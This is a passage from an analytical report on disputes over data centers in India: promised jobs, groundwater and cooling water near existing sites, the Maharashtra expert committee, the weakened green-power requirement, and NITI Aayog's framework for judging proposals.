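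The administration expects the solar plant to earn Rs 180 crore (about $19 million) a year for the state irrigation corporation to spend on maintaining the dam and its canals. Farmers could benefit from that. The fishermen would benefit much less, though they would bear most of the harm, and officials have not announced a share of the revenue for them.

### 2,800 jobs from a project with half its parts

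Officials and JW Global still promise 2,800 permanent jobs, the April memorandum's highest estimate for all four parts of the project. Without the hydrogen plant and the reactor, the same estimates add up to 1,250 to 1,500 jobs, including 750 to 1,000 at the data center. Unless the developers have added jobs elsewhere, the 2,800 figure is out of date.

The data center would cost at least $12 million per permanent job, more than Google's project in Visakhapatnam would. But Pawar was wrong to say that it would create no new jobs. Construction of the remaining parts could temporarily employ 7,000 to 13,000 people. Most of the 40,000 "direct and indirect" jobs would have to come from other businesses.

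### The revised memorandum and the promised hearing

In November, officials said the state and the developers would sign a revised memorandum covering only the data center, the solar plant and the batteries. They also promised that nothing would go ahead without a public hearing. The promise matters because India's environmental rules generally exempt building projects from public consultation, so residents may not be able to force a hearing by going to court. Pawar had asked for a hearing within two months of the blockade.

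At a press conference in mid-November, Mohite-Patil said that the collector had canceled the hydrogen plant and the reactor only orally, and he asked the government to publish an order or letter, according to Sakal's *सोलापूर- उजनीतील डेटा सेंटरप्रश्नी जनसुनावणी घ्या, अन्यथा लढा तीव्र करू*. He had sent the chief minister, the collector and other officials 22 questions about irrigation, pollution, fishing and wildlife, and said that only a junior engineer had replied. He also asked what kind of work the 2,800 jobs would involve. He said that farmers would instead welcome factories to process the district's bananas and pomegranates, and threatened a torchlight march if the state didn't hold the hearing.

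Pudhari News' *Karmala Farmers Protest* (2026) reported that around November 19, farmers in Karmala, an area beside the reservoir, held mock last rites for politicians who support the project. By early December, neither a signed revision nor a date for the hearing appeared to be public.

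## Villages that already live beside data centers

The directory Data Center Map lists 305 data centers in India, DW reported in August 2026. The experience of people who live near them could help residents of Thane and Visakhapatnam judge what to expect. So far, that experience supports the doubts about jobs, but the evidence on water is much less clear. Wells have dried up near several data centers, but in the best-documented places the decline began before the centers opened. Nobody has published the readings that would show whether the centers made it worse.

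### Tusiana and the Yotta park

Tusiana is a village of about 2,000 people in Greater Noida, near Delhi. In 2022 the Indian company Yotta opened a 20-acre data center park at the entrance to the village. When Down To Earth reported from there in November 2025, one of the park's six planned buildings was running, with a capacity of 30 MW. The full park would have 160 MW.

Villagers told the magazine that the park had brought them neither jobs nor better living conditions. Satish Chand, who worked on the site as a laborer, expected that the company would not need people like him once construction ended. The road beside the park is wide and freshly paved, but a kilometer farther on, the streets are broken and the drains are open. The government, not Yotta, is responsible for the drains, but it's easy to see why villagers resent the contrast.

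Their main fear about water is over the five buildings yet to be built. Rahul Bhatti, a shopkeeper, said there was no shortage yet. Chand said people found water at 20 to 30 feet two decades ago and now have to dig at least 80 feet. Much of that decline probably happened before the park opened. An official report from 2023 found that the district was extracting about 5 percent more groundwater than nature replaces each year, according to Down To Earth.

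Chand also remembers workers drilling borewells about 200 feet deep on the site. Yotta denies digging any and says the data center uses no groundwater. Both accounts could be right if the drilling had another purpose, such as putting rainwater back into the ground. A site inspection could probably settle the question.

Yotta told Financial Express that the center can treat 50,000 liters of sewage a day and reuses the water for landscaping, cleaning and flushing. That doesn't explain where the center gets the 6 million liters a year that Yotta says it uses for cooling. Officials at the Greater Noida authority, which promises data centers water around the clock, could not tell Down To Earth where the centers got their water or how much they used.

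Yotta's low figure for cooling is plausible because the company uses air-cooled chillers, according to *Data centres turn to air cooling to ease India's water woes* (Das, 2026). Its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, called concerns about water overstated and said that a 100 MW center in India uses as much water as a restaurant. At the rate Yotta gives for its own center, 100 MW would need about 55,000 liters a day, enough for a restaurant with almost 800 seats at the 70 liters per seat that Indian planners usually allow. That amount is still about 1 percent of what a center of the same size with cooling towers would need.

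### Falling groundwater in Khora

The water shortage is much worse in Khora, a crowded neighborhood on the border between Noida and Ghaziabad. One resident told Down To Earth that the water level had fallen from 120 feet below ground in the early 2000s to about 600 feet. In August 2026 the head of the residents' association told DW that some people had to drill 1,000 to 1,200 feet. Many families have moved away.

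AdaniConneX, the company developing Google's sites in Visakhapatnam, has built a data center about 1.2 km from Khora. The center was still under construction in November 2025, so it can't have caused a decline that began two decades earlier, but it could add to the problem. Ghaziabad extracted about 74 billion liters of groundwater in 2024–25, which was 272 percent of the sustainable amount. Down To Earth estimates that the 150 MW center would use 3.9 billion liters a year if it had cooling towers, which would be about 5 percent of Ghaziabad's extraction.

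AdaniConneX says it uses air-cooled chillers, which would make its share far smaller, but it did not answer DW's questions about water use. Noida has more than 20 data centers, and Prateek Aggarwal of the research group CEEW told DW that the real strain comes from many centers sharing one aquifer, so a figure for a single building would not show their combined effect.

### Mekaguda's case against Microsoft

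Microsoft bought 22 acres in Mekaguda, a dairy-farming village near Hyderabad, in March 2022 for a data center. In July 2023, 56 residents filed a petition in the Telangana High Court against Microsoft and 35 other companies and public bodies, according to a 2024 investigation by the news site Rest of World, republished by Scroll. No court has yet decided whether Microsoft encroached on or polluted a lake at Mekaguda.

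The residents alleged that Microsoft had fenced off about 380 meters of a cart track and dumped waste in Tungakunta Lake and borewells. They also blamed local industry in general for pollution that harmed their cattle. Land Conflict Watch's *Data centre and dispossession* adds that the petition alleged groundwater pollution in five villages with 20,000 people.

Microsoft denied the allegations in September 2023 and asked the court to dismiss the petition, arguing that an IT company does not dump industrial waste. That argument is reasonable for a finished data center, but constructing any building can produce a lot of mud and debris. Microsoft also accused the village head, Chinthalapally Pandu Ranga Reddy, of exploiting his position for personal gain, which he denies.

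Rest of World's reporters visited twice in July 2024 and saw pipes sticking out of Microsoft's boundary wall into piles of mud. Outside the wall, they saw land that had been cleared and fenced off with barbed wire. They could not establish what the pipes were for or who had put up the fence, and Microsoft did not reply to an email about them. Jayesh Ranjan, the state's top IT official, said that Microsoft had made no errors and that irrigation officers inspected the site regularly. His government was also pressing for the center to be finished by 2025, so the officers' reports would be better evidence than his assurance.

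On May 2, 2024, a judge refused to order Microsoft to stop the alleged activities while the case was pending, calling the request "vague". The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. The case was still pending on September 10, 2025, according to Land Conflict Watch, and no news outlet appears to have reported a judgment by early December 2026.

### What researchers heard in Mekaguda

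A more recent study, *Just AI, Just Land* by Kanjilal, Singh and Dangwal, covers Mekaguda and Begarikancha, a village next to an AWS data center. It draws on 10 interviews, some with outside experts, and six group discussions. Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Citizen Jury* (2026), a presentation of the findings, reports no immediate water scarcity in Mekaguda, where a state program supplies piped water every day. People near the data centers had not noticed more power cuts either. Residents worried about pollution in the lake, but the researchers could not link it to the data center because there are factories nearby.

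The researchers are critical of data centers and would have had little reason to play down a shortage, which makes these findings more credible. But the findings may show little about an operating data center. Microsoft planned to finish the building in 2025, and it's unclear from public accounts whether its computers are running.

According to the same presentation, groundwater in Rangareddy, the surrounding district, fell by about 1.47 meters in 2025. This figure cannot show the effect of a single 22-acre site, because the district also has farms, factories and fast-growing suburbs.

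*Seeding change*, which the researchers wrote for APC, the network that funded them, gives a more negative account. It says that people in one village already buy drinking water and that pollution in another has affected cattle and farming, but it doesn't show that data centers caused these problems.

Microsoft's consultants expected the Mekaguda center to employ 180 people, and the researchers found that local people mostly got low-paid security or maintenance work. Land prices there have risen five- or sixfold in two years, which helps owners who are free to sell. Many poorer families, like the farmers at Tarluvada, hold government-assigned land that they can't freely sell. A local Communist Party official said that such families received Rs 7.9 lakh an acre when the market price was Rs 1 crore, about 13 times as much.

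In 2024 Reddy wanted the Microsoft building torn down. By May 2026, people from both villages were mainly seeking fair payment for their land through the courts, according to Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Comic Postcards Just AI Just Land Perspective from the Field* (2026).

### Dry wells in Bengaluru

Bengaluru, India's largest technology hub, has 31 data centers, many of them in the eastern area of Whitefield. Down To Earth visited people living near a 4 MW center there that belongs to the American company Iron Mountain and its Indian partner. Ashok, who owns a small business, said in 2025 that his area's borewells had run dry five years earlier. City water came once a week. This center probably didn't cause the wells to fail, because the state committee that cleared it discussed it in 2022, after they had dried up. Neither Ashok nor the manager of a nearby apartment complex knew what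 a data center was.

The operator had asked for 10,000 liters of water a day, about one tanker truckload. The 100-home apartment complex buys four or five tankers a day. If the center uses only the amount requested, its effect on the neighborhood must be small. But the committee allowed it to take water from the city's water board or from "the company's own source", and the board says it doesn't supply the building. The center could be using recycled water or its own borewell.

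In Electronic City, another technology district, nearly 150 housing estates depend on water tankers because they aren't connected to the city's pipes. A citizens' group there believes data centers are making the water shortage worse, according to CNA's *Water scarcity, land protests cast shadow over Bengaluru's AI ambitions*. The group may be right, since tankers often carry groundwater that data centers could also be pumping, but it offered no measurements.

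Bengaluru extracts 177 percent of the groundwater that nature replaces, according to official data from 2025 in OpenCity's *How Data Centres Are Drawing on Bengaluru’s Groundwater*. The figure is 169 percent for Devanahalli, an area north of the city where the state has approved at least eight data centers.

One of those approvals looks much more worrying than Iron Mountain's. In 2024 the state allotted 650,000 liters of water a day to a data center planned in Akkalenahalli Mallenahalli, a village of about 250 people. That would meet the household needs of about 4,800 people. The water would probably come from borewells that serve 11 villages, but the area has no groundwater left for future use, according to the official groundwater report. Down To Earth could not confirm whether construction had begun.

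### Four figures for Bengaluru's water use

Public figures for the water use of Bengaluru's data centers range from a few thousand liters to 20 million liters a day, but they measure different things.

| Source | Liters a day | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Water board records | 4,300 | Supply to five data centers |
| Down To Earth | 2.2 million | Permissions for Bengaluru's centers and one nearby |
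| State IT department | 4 million | Rough estimate for all 32 centers in Karnataka |
| Shashank Palur, hydrologist | 20 million | Bengaluru, based on a rule of thumb |

The water board's figure comes to less than 900 liters per center, enough for about 20 office workers. Any substantial amount of cooling water must come from somewhere else. The board also can't measure how much water a data center uses if it shares a building and a water connection with other companies.

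The other figures aren't measurements of water use either. *In Bengaluru's water-stressed areas sit most of its data centres* (Kava, 2026) reports that the IT department based its estimate on informal conversations with operators. Palur assumed 26 million liters a year per megawatt. That is the rate for older cooling towers and is far too high for air-cooled chillers.

Some centers use cooling towers, although Gupta claims that the Indian industry doesn't use water-cooled chillers "at all". A pilot plant in Bengaluru supplies highly treated sewage for cooling towers at a data center, according to Deccan Herald's *Bengaluru's 'white water' revolution*. The city's actual total may therefore be well below Palur's estimate but above the IT department's.

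In April 2026 the water board's chairman told Kava that the board had only recently received instructions to collect data on the industry. Developers have to declare a water source when they apply for approval, but Kava found that no agency checks afterwards whether they use it.

### What the companies publish

Down To Earth reviewed reports by six large operators and found no water figures for individual data centers. The latest Indian totals it found for Nxtra, STT, Sify and CtrlS add up to about 1.35 billion liters a year. That is less than 1 percent of the widely quoted national estimate, although the years differ and some companies count the water they withdraw while others count only what they use up.

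Even a company's total can be hard to interpret. Sify, which has about 200 MW of capacity, reported withdrawing 6.1 billion liters of water in the fiscal year ending March 2024 and 307 million the next year, a 20-fold drop. At full load, the first figure would work out to 3.5 liters per kWh, more than even older cooling towers typically use, and the second to less than 0.2. Sify could hardly have replaced almost all its cooling equipment in a year, so it more likely made an error or changed what it counted. The company told Financial Express that an independent party checks its sustainability disclosures.

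NTT, a Japanese operator, published its worldwide water use for 2023 but left water out of its next report. Yotta doesn't publish how many liters of water it uses per kWh.

### Judging promises at the newer sites

Without records from working data centers, people in Thane and Visakhapatnam can't easily check what Amazon and Google tell them. A year of water and electricity readings from one large air-cooled center in India would be better evidence than the companies' assurances, and might also calm some fears. Alexander Smith, a Google infrastructure executive, acknowledged to Das that concerns sometimes arise because companies don't report transparently. Hindustan Times' *Water-guzzling data centres need treated used water* notes that Indian data centers have no standard way of reporting how efficiently they use water or where it comes from.

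Some records of data centers' groundwater use probably exist already. An official at the groundwater department in Tusiana's district told Down To Earth that companies with permits to pump groundwater must install flow meters and send in weekly readings. The magazine asked which data centers had permits and how much they pumped, but got no answer. Three other local authorities had also not answered its formal information requests when it published. The government could release the permits and readings without waiting for new disclosure rules. If the records show no permit for Yotta, that would support the company's statement that it uses no groundwater.

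The gap also puts residents at a disadvantage in court. In October 2026 the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which is also hearing the case against Google's project, dismissed a petition by villagers who feared that a beverage factory would deplete their groundwater. The court held that unsupported fears were not enough to stop a factory with the required approvals (Verma, 2026, *Villagers’ Concerns Over Groundwater Depletion Not Enough To Halt Beverage Factory*). This is less of a problem for the Visakhapatnam petition because it mainly challenges how the state approved the project. But to prove that a working data center has lowered the water level in their wells, residents would need readings they usually don't have.

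Existing sites could also provide evidence for the dispute over noise and exhaust. Yotta's park has 30 diesel generators of 2.25 MW, each about the same size as one of the 193 that Amazon plans in Thane. An engineer could measure noise and pollution during a generator test at Tusiana and use the results to estimate what Amazon's neighbors would experience.

A fair comparison of groundwater levels, like one of noise and heat in Thane, needs readings from before a data center opens. Villagers in Tusiana have only their memories of how deep the water used to be. Someone could still record water levels at Thane, Visakhapatnam and Ujani before the data centers there open.

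## How governments have responded

Maharashtra, the state that includes Thane and Ujani, appointed an expert committee in October 2026 to study the effects of data centers. Four months earlier, it had increased its subsidies for building them and almost halved the share of renewable power they must use. The national government has published advice for the states and is preparing a policy. By early December, it had set no binding limits specifically on data centers' use of water or electricity.

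### The Kakodkar committee

The state promised the committee before the large protests in Thane began. On June 25, 2026, Manisha Kayande, a member of the Shiv Sena, one of the governing parties, questioned the government in the state's upper house about data centers' water and energy use, their noise and how many jobs they really create. The industries minister, Uday Samant, replied that the government would ask the nuclear scientist Anil Kakodkar to lead a study, according to Prokerala's *Maharashtra plans expert panel to assess environmental impact of data centres* (2026).

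Hindustan Times' *Aaditya demands stay on Thane data centre* later presented the committee as a response to a protest in Thane. But Samant spoke four days after the petition against Amazon's project started and more than three weeks before the human chain. The protests may have made it harder for the government to drop the idea of a committee.

The government took three and a half months to appoint the committee. According to ETV Bharat, the government issued the resolution on October 12 and gave the 17 members three months to report, so the report is due by January 12, 2027. The members will study how data centers affect water, energy, air quality, noise and local ecosystems. They will also recommend guidelines for greener centers and a standard procedure for handling projects. They can request information from government departments, consult research institutes and set up subcommittees.

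Press reports identify 14 of the 17 members by name or post. Apart from Kakodkar, eight are senior officials or heads of state agencies, including the electricity distribution and transmission companies. Three are researchers, including M.V. Rane of IIT Bombay. The other two work for data center companies. Prasad Kalyanaraman is a vice president at Amazon's AWS, and Srinivasa P is a senior vice president at Yotta.

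None of the committee's 14 members represents residents, farmers or a city government, although Samant had said in June that city governments would take part. The two executives know a lot about cooling and could provide data that outsiders rarely see. But Amazon has a direct interest in the result, and the people living next to its site have no comparable way to influence it. The committee could partly correct this by inviting written evidence from residents and publishing it alongside the companies'.

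The committee must also examine "public misconceptions" about data centers and write guidelines for informing residents and elected representatives, according to Hindustan Times' *State expands data centre footprint but appoints panel to probe environmental cost*. Some residents do have misconceptions. At Ujani, for example, protesters' estimate of the data center's water use is more than ten times too high. But officials have also given figures that don't fit the cooling systems they describe, so the committee should check both sides' claims.

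The state kept approving projects while it waited for the report. Around the time it appointed the committee, it issued letters of intent for 12 more, bringing its count of existing and proposed data centers to 32. Eleven of the 12 are in the Mumbai region, including a data center park in Ambernath that would cover about 656 acres, 12 times the area of Amazon's site in Thane.

The committee's appointment does not stop construction in Thane. In late October, opposition politicians asked for a stay, but by early December no news outlet appears to have reported a stay or any findings from the committee.

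### Buffer zones and recycled water

The state's pollution control board is drafting rules that could come closer to what Thane's residents want. Gajara's *Maharashtra To Soon Have A Data Centre Policy* reported in September that the rules, which the board was drafting with IIT Bombay, would require buffer zones between homes and data centers. They may also require recycled water for cooling and barriers against low-frequency noise. The board's chairman, Siddhesh Kadam, said he wanted to address the environmental problems while still attracting investment.

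How much the buffer zones help will depend on their width, which the board has not announced. They would probably apply only to future projects, so probably not to Amazon's data center, which already has its clearance. The board could still help Thane's residents through the center's pollution permits, for instance by restricting when Amazon tests its generators.

Samant promised in June that data centers would get drinking water only for their staff and would otherwise use highly treated sewage. He said Amazon was investing about Rs 500 crore (roughly $54 million) in treatment and supply, and the investment firm Blackstone about Rs 2,000 crore. Amazon plans to cool other centers in the region with recycled sewage, so its investment doesn't show that the Thane center will use water for cooling.

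Samant also said planned projects around Khalapur and Taloja needed 200 million liters of water and those in the Trans-Thane Creek industrial area another 100 million, presumably per day. By the rule of thumb for cooling towers, 300 million liters a day could cool 6.3 to 6.7 GW of data centers at full load, more than three times India's present capacity. The state therefore seems to be planning for evaporative cooling on a very large scale. Using recycled sewage could protect the drinking water supply, but supplying 300 million liters a day would require as much treatment capacity as the city of Thane has. The treatment plants would have to be ready before the data centers open.

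### From 100 percent green power to 51

Samant told the upper house that every data center in Maharashtra would be a "green data center". The state's green data center policy dates from October 2024 and covers large parks that can house several data centers. The government amended it by resolution on June 9, 2026, about two weeks before Samant spoke. Power Peak Digest's *Maharashtra expands green data center park policy statewide* summarizes the resolution.

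| | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parks eligible for incentives | 3 | 20 |
| Area | Mumbai region | Whole state |
| Green power for core operations | 100 percent | 51 percent |
| Investment that counts toward incentives | Developer's only | Owner's, developer's and tenants' |
| Land reserved for business incubators | 2 percent | None |

The changes also apply to projects the state had already approved under the 2024 policy, so developers who accepted the 100 percent requirement can now meet a lower one and receive larger subsidies.

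In Hindustan Times' *State expands data centre policy’s scope, incentives*, P. Anbalagan, the top official in the industries department, defended the cut. He said India did not have enough batteries and other storage to supply renewable power around the clock, and that international customers generally wanted power they could trace to a renewable source rather than 100 percent green power.

He is right that supplying only renewable power at every hour is difficult. But the renewable energy developers Tripathi and colleagues interviewed thought up to about 80 percent was feasible with batteries and a mix of solar and wind farms in different regions. The state could have chosen a figure much closer to that. It could also have required companies to buy enough renewable power each year to match their total use, even if they draw other power from the grid at night.

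Under Maharashtra's 51 percent minimum for renewable energy, a 1 GW data center running at full load could now use up to 4.3 TWh a year from coal or other non-renewable sources, nearly half as much electricity as all of India's data centers used in the fiscal year to March 2025. Gujarat set the same minimum in July, according to The Indian Express' *Explained* (2026). In October, the renewable energy company ReNew signed a preliminary agreement for a 750 MW data center park near Mumbai on the same terms (Singh, 2026, *ReNew signs MoU with Maharashtra for ₹70,000 crore green data centre park*).

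Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis said the changes were necessary to reach the state's target of 30 to 40 GW of data centers by 2047. He expects Maharashtra's generating capacity to grow from 57 GW, of which 21 percent is renewable, to 93 GW with 52 percent renewable by 2030. If that happens, the 51 percent requirement will hold data centers to roughly the state's average mix. But renewable capacity would have to roughly quadruple in four years, from about 12 GW to 48 GW.

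Parks with at least Rs 30,000 crore (about $3.2 billion) of investment also get an electricity subsidy of Rs 1 per kilowatt-hour for 10 years, and those with twice as much get it for 20. Hindustan Times reported Rs 1 per unit as the price of the electricity, but *Green data centres in India* (Shetty and Chandra, 2026), a lawyers' guide, and Power Peak Digest both describe it as the subsidy. For a 1 GW park at full load, the subsidy would come to about Rs 876 crore (roughly $94 million) a year.

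The largest parks can also receive up to 75 percent of their eligible investment in buildings and equipment. For a Rs 60,000 crore park, that could be as much as Rs 45,000 crore if all the investment qualified. The state could reasonably have asked for more renewable power in return for sums this large.

### NITI Aayog's advice to the states

On October 14, two days after Maharashtra appointed its committee, the think tank NITI Aayog published its framework for evaluating data center proposals. It prepared the framework with the consultancy Deloitte and consulted several ministries, according to Hindustan Times' *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability*. The framework has five parts: power; water and cooling; location and environment; economic value; and governance.

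NITI Aayog recommends that the developer, the local distribution company and the state transmission utility write a joint "power readiness and ramp-up plan" before the state approves a project. According to Outlook India's *Why NITI Aayog Wants States to Check Power, Water*, the plan should set out how much power the center will need each year, which parts of the grid need upgrading, who will pay and when the work will be finished. The state would then allow the center to draw more power only after the upgrades were working. Developers would pay for equipment that serves only them and split the cost of shared upgrades with everyone else who benefits.

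Data centers that need more than 20 MW should also be ready for automated demand response, which means their equipment can draw less power from the grid when the state's grid operator sends a signal. They can do this by postponing some computing, using batteries or starting their generators.

NITI Aayog recommended that states prepare a season-by-season water balance for the river catchment around a data center, looking 20 to 30 years ahead. The balance would compare all water sources with all needs, including those of homes and farms. NITI Aayog wrote that allocations to data centers "should not reduce dependable supply for existing users" (Raj, 2026, *States must assess resource needs before approving data centres*). Recycled water would count as part of a center's supply only once the developer had a contract and a working connection.

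NITI Aayog recommends that states choose suitable zones for data centers in advance and mark "red zones" where they restrict building because of water shortages, natural hazards or land-use conflicts. For large campuses, it also recommends a community impact assessment covering water, traffic, emissions, noise, waste and local jobs.

NITI Aayog proposed judging projects by their economic value after subtracting government support. States would pay incentives in stages as companies met targets for jobs, local purchasing, renewable energy and efficient water use, and could suspend payments if companies missed them. The Indian Express reports that NITI Aayog also proposed audits, led by the IT ministry, to check whether operators keep their promises.

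States can ignore NITI Aayog's data center framework. NITI Aayog said it was meant to support decisions, not to add a layer of regulation, according to The Tribune's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework*. Because states compete for projects, few may want to apply the framework's tests strictly. The national government could change that by making a few of the tests a condition of its own tax holiday.

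### How the tests would apply in Thane

Amazon's data center in Thane would need 422 MW, well above the 20 MW threshold. A power readiness plan would show when the center will reach full load and whether the transmission lines into the region, which also serve homes, can carry it. If the lines needed strengthening, Amazon could start some of its computers but would have to wait for the upgrade before using more power.

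Demand response could help residents during a summer power shortage, but if Amazon met a request to cut demand by starting its diesel generators, nearby families would get more noise and exhaust on the hottest days. NITI Aayog advises states to assess alternatives to diesel. In Thane, the state could require Amazon to use batteries or postpone computing instead, and to run the generators only during power failures.

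The state could not complete the water test with the public figures, because the city's figure for the center's water supply is still about 100 times Amazon's. The project would probably pass easily if Amazon's figure is right, but if the city's is right, the state would need to see a signed contract, a working pipeline and a backup source that doesn't take water from residents.

Thane would probably do worst on location. Homes are so close to the planned buildings that a community impact assessment would have to address the noise residents would hear, which could lead to better barriers or more distance between the homes and the machines. But NITI Aayog wants states to choose suitable zones before companies buy land, and Amazon bought this site in 2022. An assessment also doesn't guarantee residents a hearing, since engineers can calculate noise levels without asking residents whether they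 accept them.

### A national policy in its third version

Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, announced the planned national policy on the day NITI Aayog published its framework, but gave no date for it. He said data centers in some countries were taking electricity from consumers, who then paid more, and added, "We don't want to get into that." He was unusually direct in acknowledging one of the protesters' main concerns, but the policy will need rules on grid costs to prevent the same thing in India.

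The government has tried to write a data center policy at least twice before. The IT ministry's draft *Data Centre Policy 2020* aimed to make India a "Global Data Centre hub" and proposed incentives and easier approvals. The ministry never adopted the draft, but the government later gave data centers infrastructure status, one of the draft's main proposals.

In August 2025 the ministry discussed a new draft with industry associations, developers, cloud companies and government departments, according to Digital India's *Industry Consultation Meeting of National Data Centre Policy 2025*. The ministry's notice lists no residents' or environmental groups among the participants. Business Standard reported that the draft would encourage large foreign users of Indian data centers to open AI development centers, preferably in the same city. It would also encourage states to offer land near industrial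 corridors. Building there would suit opponents in Thane, who want Amazon to build in an industrial area, but not necessarily farmers, because the corridors often cross their land.

Without a national policy, the rules depend on the state. Prateek Aggarwal, who co-wrote the white paper by Tripathi and colleagues, told Hindustan Times in August that 16 states now had policies to attract data centers, one more than in February. The five with explicit sustainability provisions are Rajasthan, Odisha, Karnataka, Tamil Nadu and Andhra Pradesh. Rajasthan's are the most comprehensive and include mandatory wastewater recycling.

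Andhra Pradesh, which is on that list, promotes seawater cooling and green energy, yet it approved Google's three sites without a detailed environmental impact assessment, so such provisions may resolve little. Tripathi and colleagues found that most state policies do not limit water or electricity use per unit of computing and have few rules on managing cooling water. Aggarwal wants a national policy requiring companies to disclose their energy, water and carbon figures, which would give people near data centers some of the evidence they lack.

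*Managing the Water-Energy Nexus in India's Rapidly Digitalizing Economy*, a December 3, 2026 white paper by the research institute TERI and the water technology company Grundfos, also calls for consistent reporting and for water-use standards that vary by site. It forecasts that data centers will use 358 billion liters of water for cooling and 45 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Cooling water demand in India's data centres to surge 139% by 2030*. That is about 8 liters per kWh, roughly four times what a cooling tower needs, even with flushing. The water forecast is probably far too high because it starts from the unreliable national figure of 150 billion liters. The recommendations don't depend on the forecast, and better reporting would make such errors easier to catch.

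### The case for building, and for quicker approval

The central government has continued to publicly promote data centers. In May 2026, Prasada called them the "data factory of the world" and said India would keep critical data at home while attracting foreign investment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Data centres are 'data factory of the world'* (2026).

Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, made a more specific economic argument when the framework came out. She said global investment in AI data centers would pass $1 trillion over the next few years, and that the world was about 50 GW short of the power they needed. She concluded that countries able to offer clean energy would gain a large part of the value. This is a good argument for building data centers in India, but it doesn't fit well with Maharashtra's decision to accept 51 percent renewable power because storage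 was too scarce.

The industry mainly asks for faster and more predictable approval. Many states promise a "single window", one office or website that handles every permit. Companies told Tripathi and colleagues that they still faced delays in getting grid connections, building permits and fire clearances. Acquiring land was their biggest obstacle after power. A company that has borrowed billions of dollars loses a lot of money if a finished building waits months for a grid connection.

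NITI Aayog supports the industry on project approvals. It recommends time limits and a public list of every permit a project needs, with the responsible authority, fee and usual processing time for each. Residents could also use the list to learn which decisions were still open and whom to contact.

Faster approval doesn't always make a project more predictable. The state cleared two of Google's sites nine days after the developer applied. At the third, Adavivaram, an Adani company is building at its own risk while a court considers whether its clearance was lawful. A fuller study might have delayed the start by some months, but it could also have deprived opponents of some of their best legal arguments.

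Companies also object to a planned national certification scheme that would cover land, power and security. Nasscom, the main technology industry association, wants the scheme to be voluntary and to recognize certificates that data centers already hold, according to Outlook Business' *Government to Press Ahead with India-Specific Data-Centre Certification Despite Industry Pushback*. Officials respond that uniform standards would simplify the different state rules. Recognizing existing certificates would keep companies from paying twice for the same inspection, but the operators who disclose least could opt out of a fully voluntary scheme.

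### Restrictions in New York and Ireland

Some governments abroad have gone further than India's. In the summer of 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an executive order that stopped construction of large new data centers for one year. This gave the state time to write rules before more projects begin, whereas Maharashtra is approving projects while its experts are still at work.

If Maharashtra imposed a similar pause, developers could move to Gujarat or Andhra Pradesh, and the state would lose construction jobs and possibly some of the investment for good. A pause limited to sites next to homes would cause much smaller losses, since most data centers in the Mumbai region are in industrial areas.

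Ireland has also introduced stricter controls. According to Tripathi and colleagues, large electricity users there must provide generation and storage on their own sites before they can connect to the grid. Such rules protect other customers from shortages, but they would not suit Thane if the generation came from gas or diesel engines beside people's homes.

The European Union's reporting rules would be easier to copy. They require any data center above 500 kilowatts to report its energy and water use. A similar rule in India would cover even the 4-megawatt Iron Mountain center in Bengaluru, whose neighbors don't know where it gets its water.
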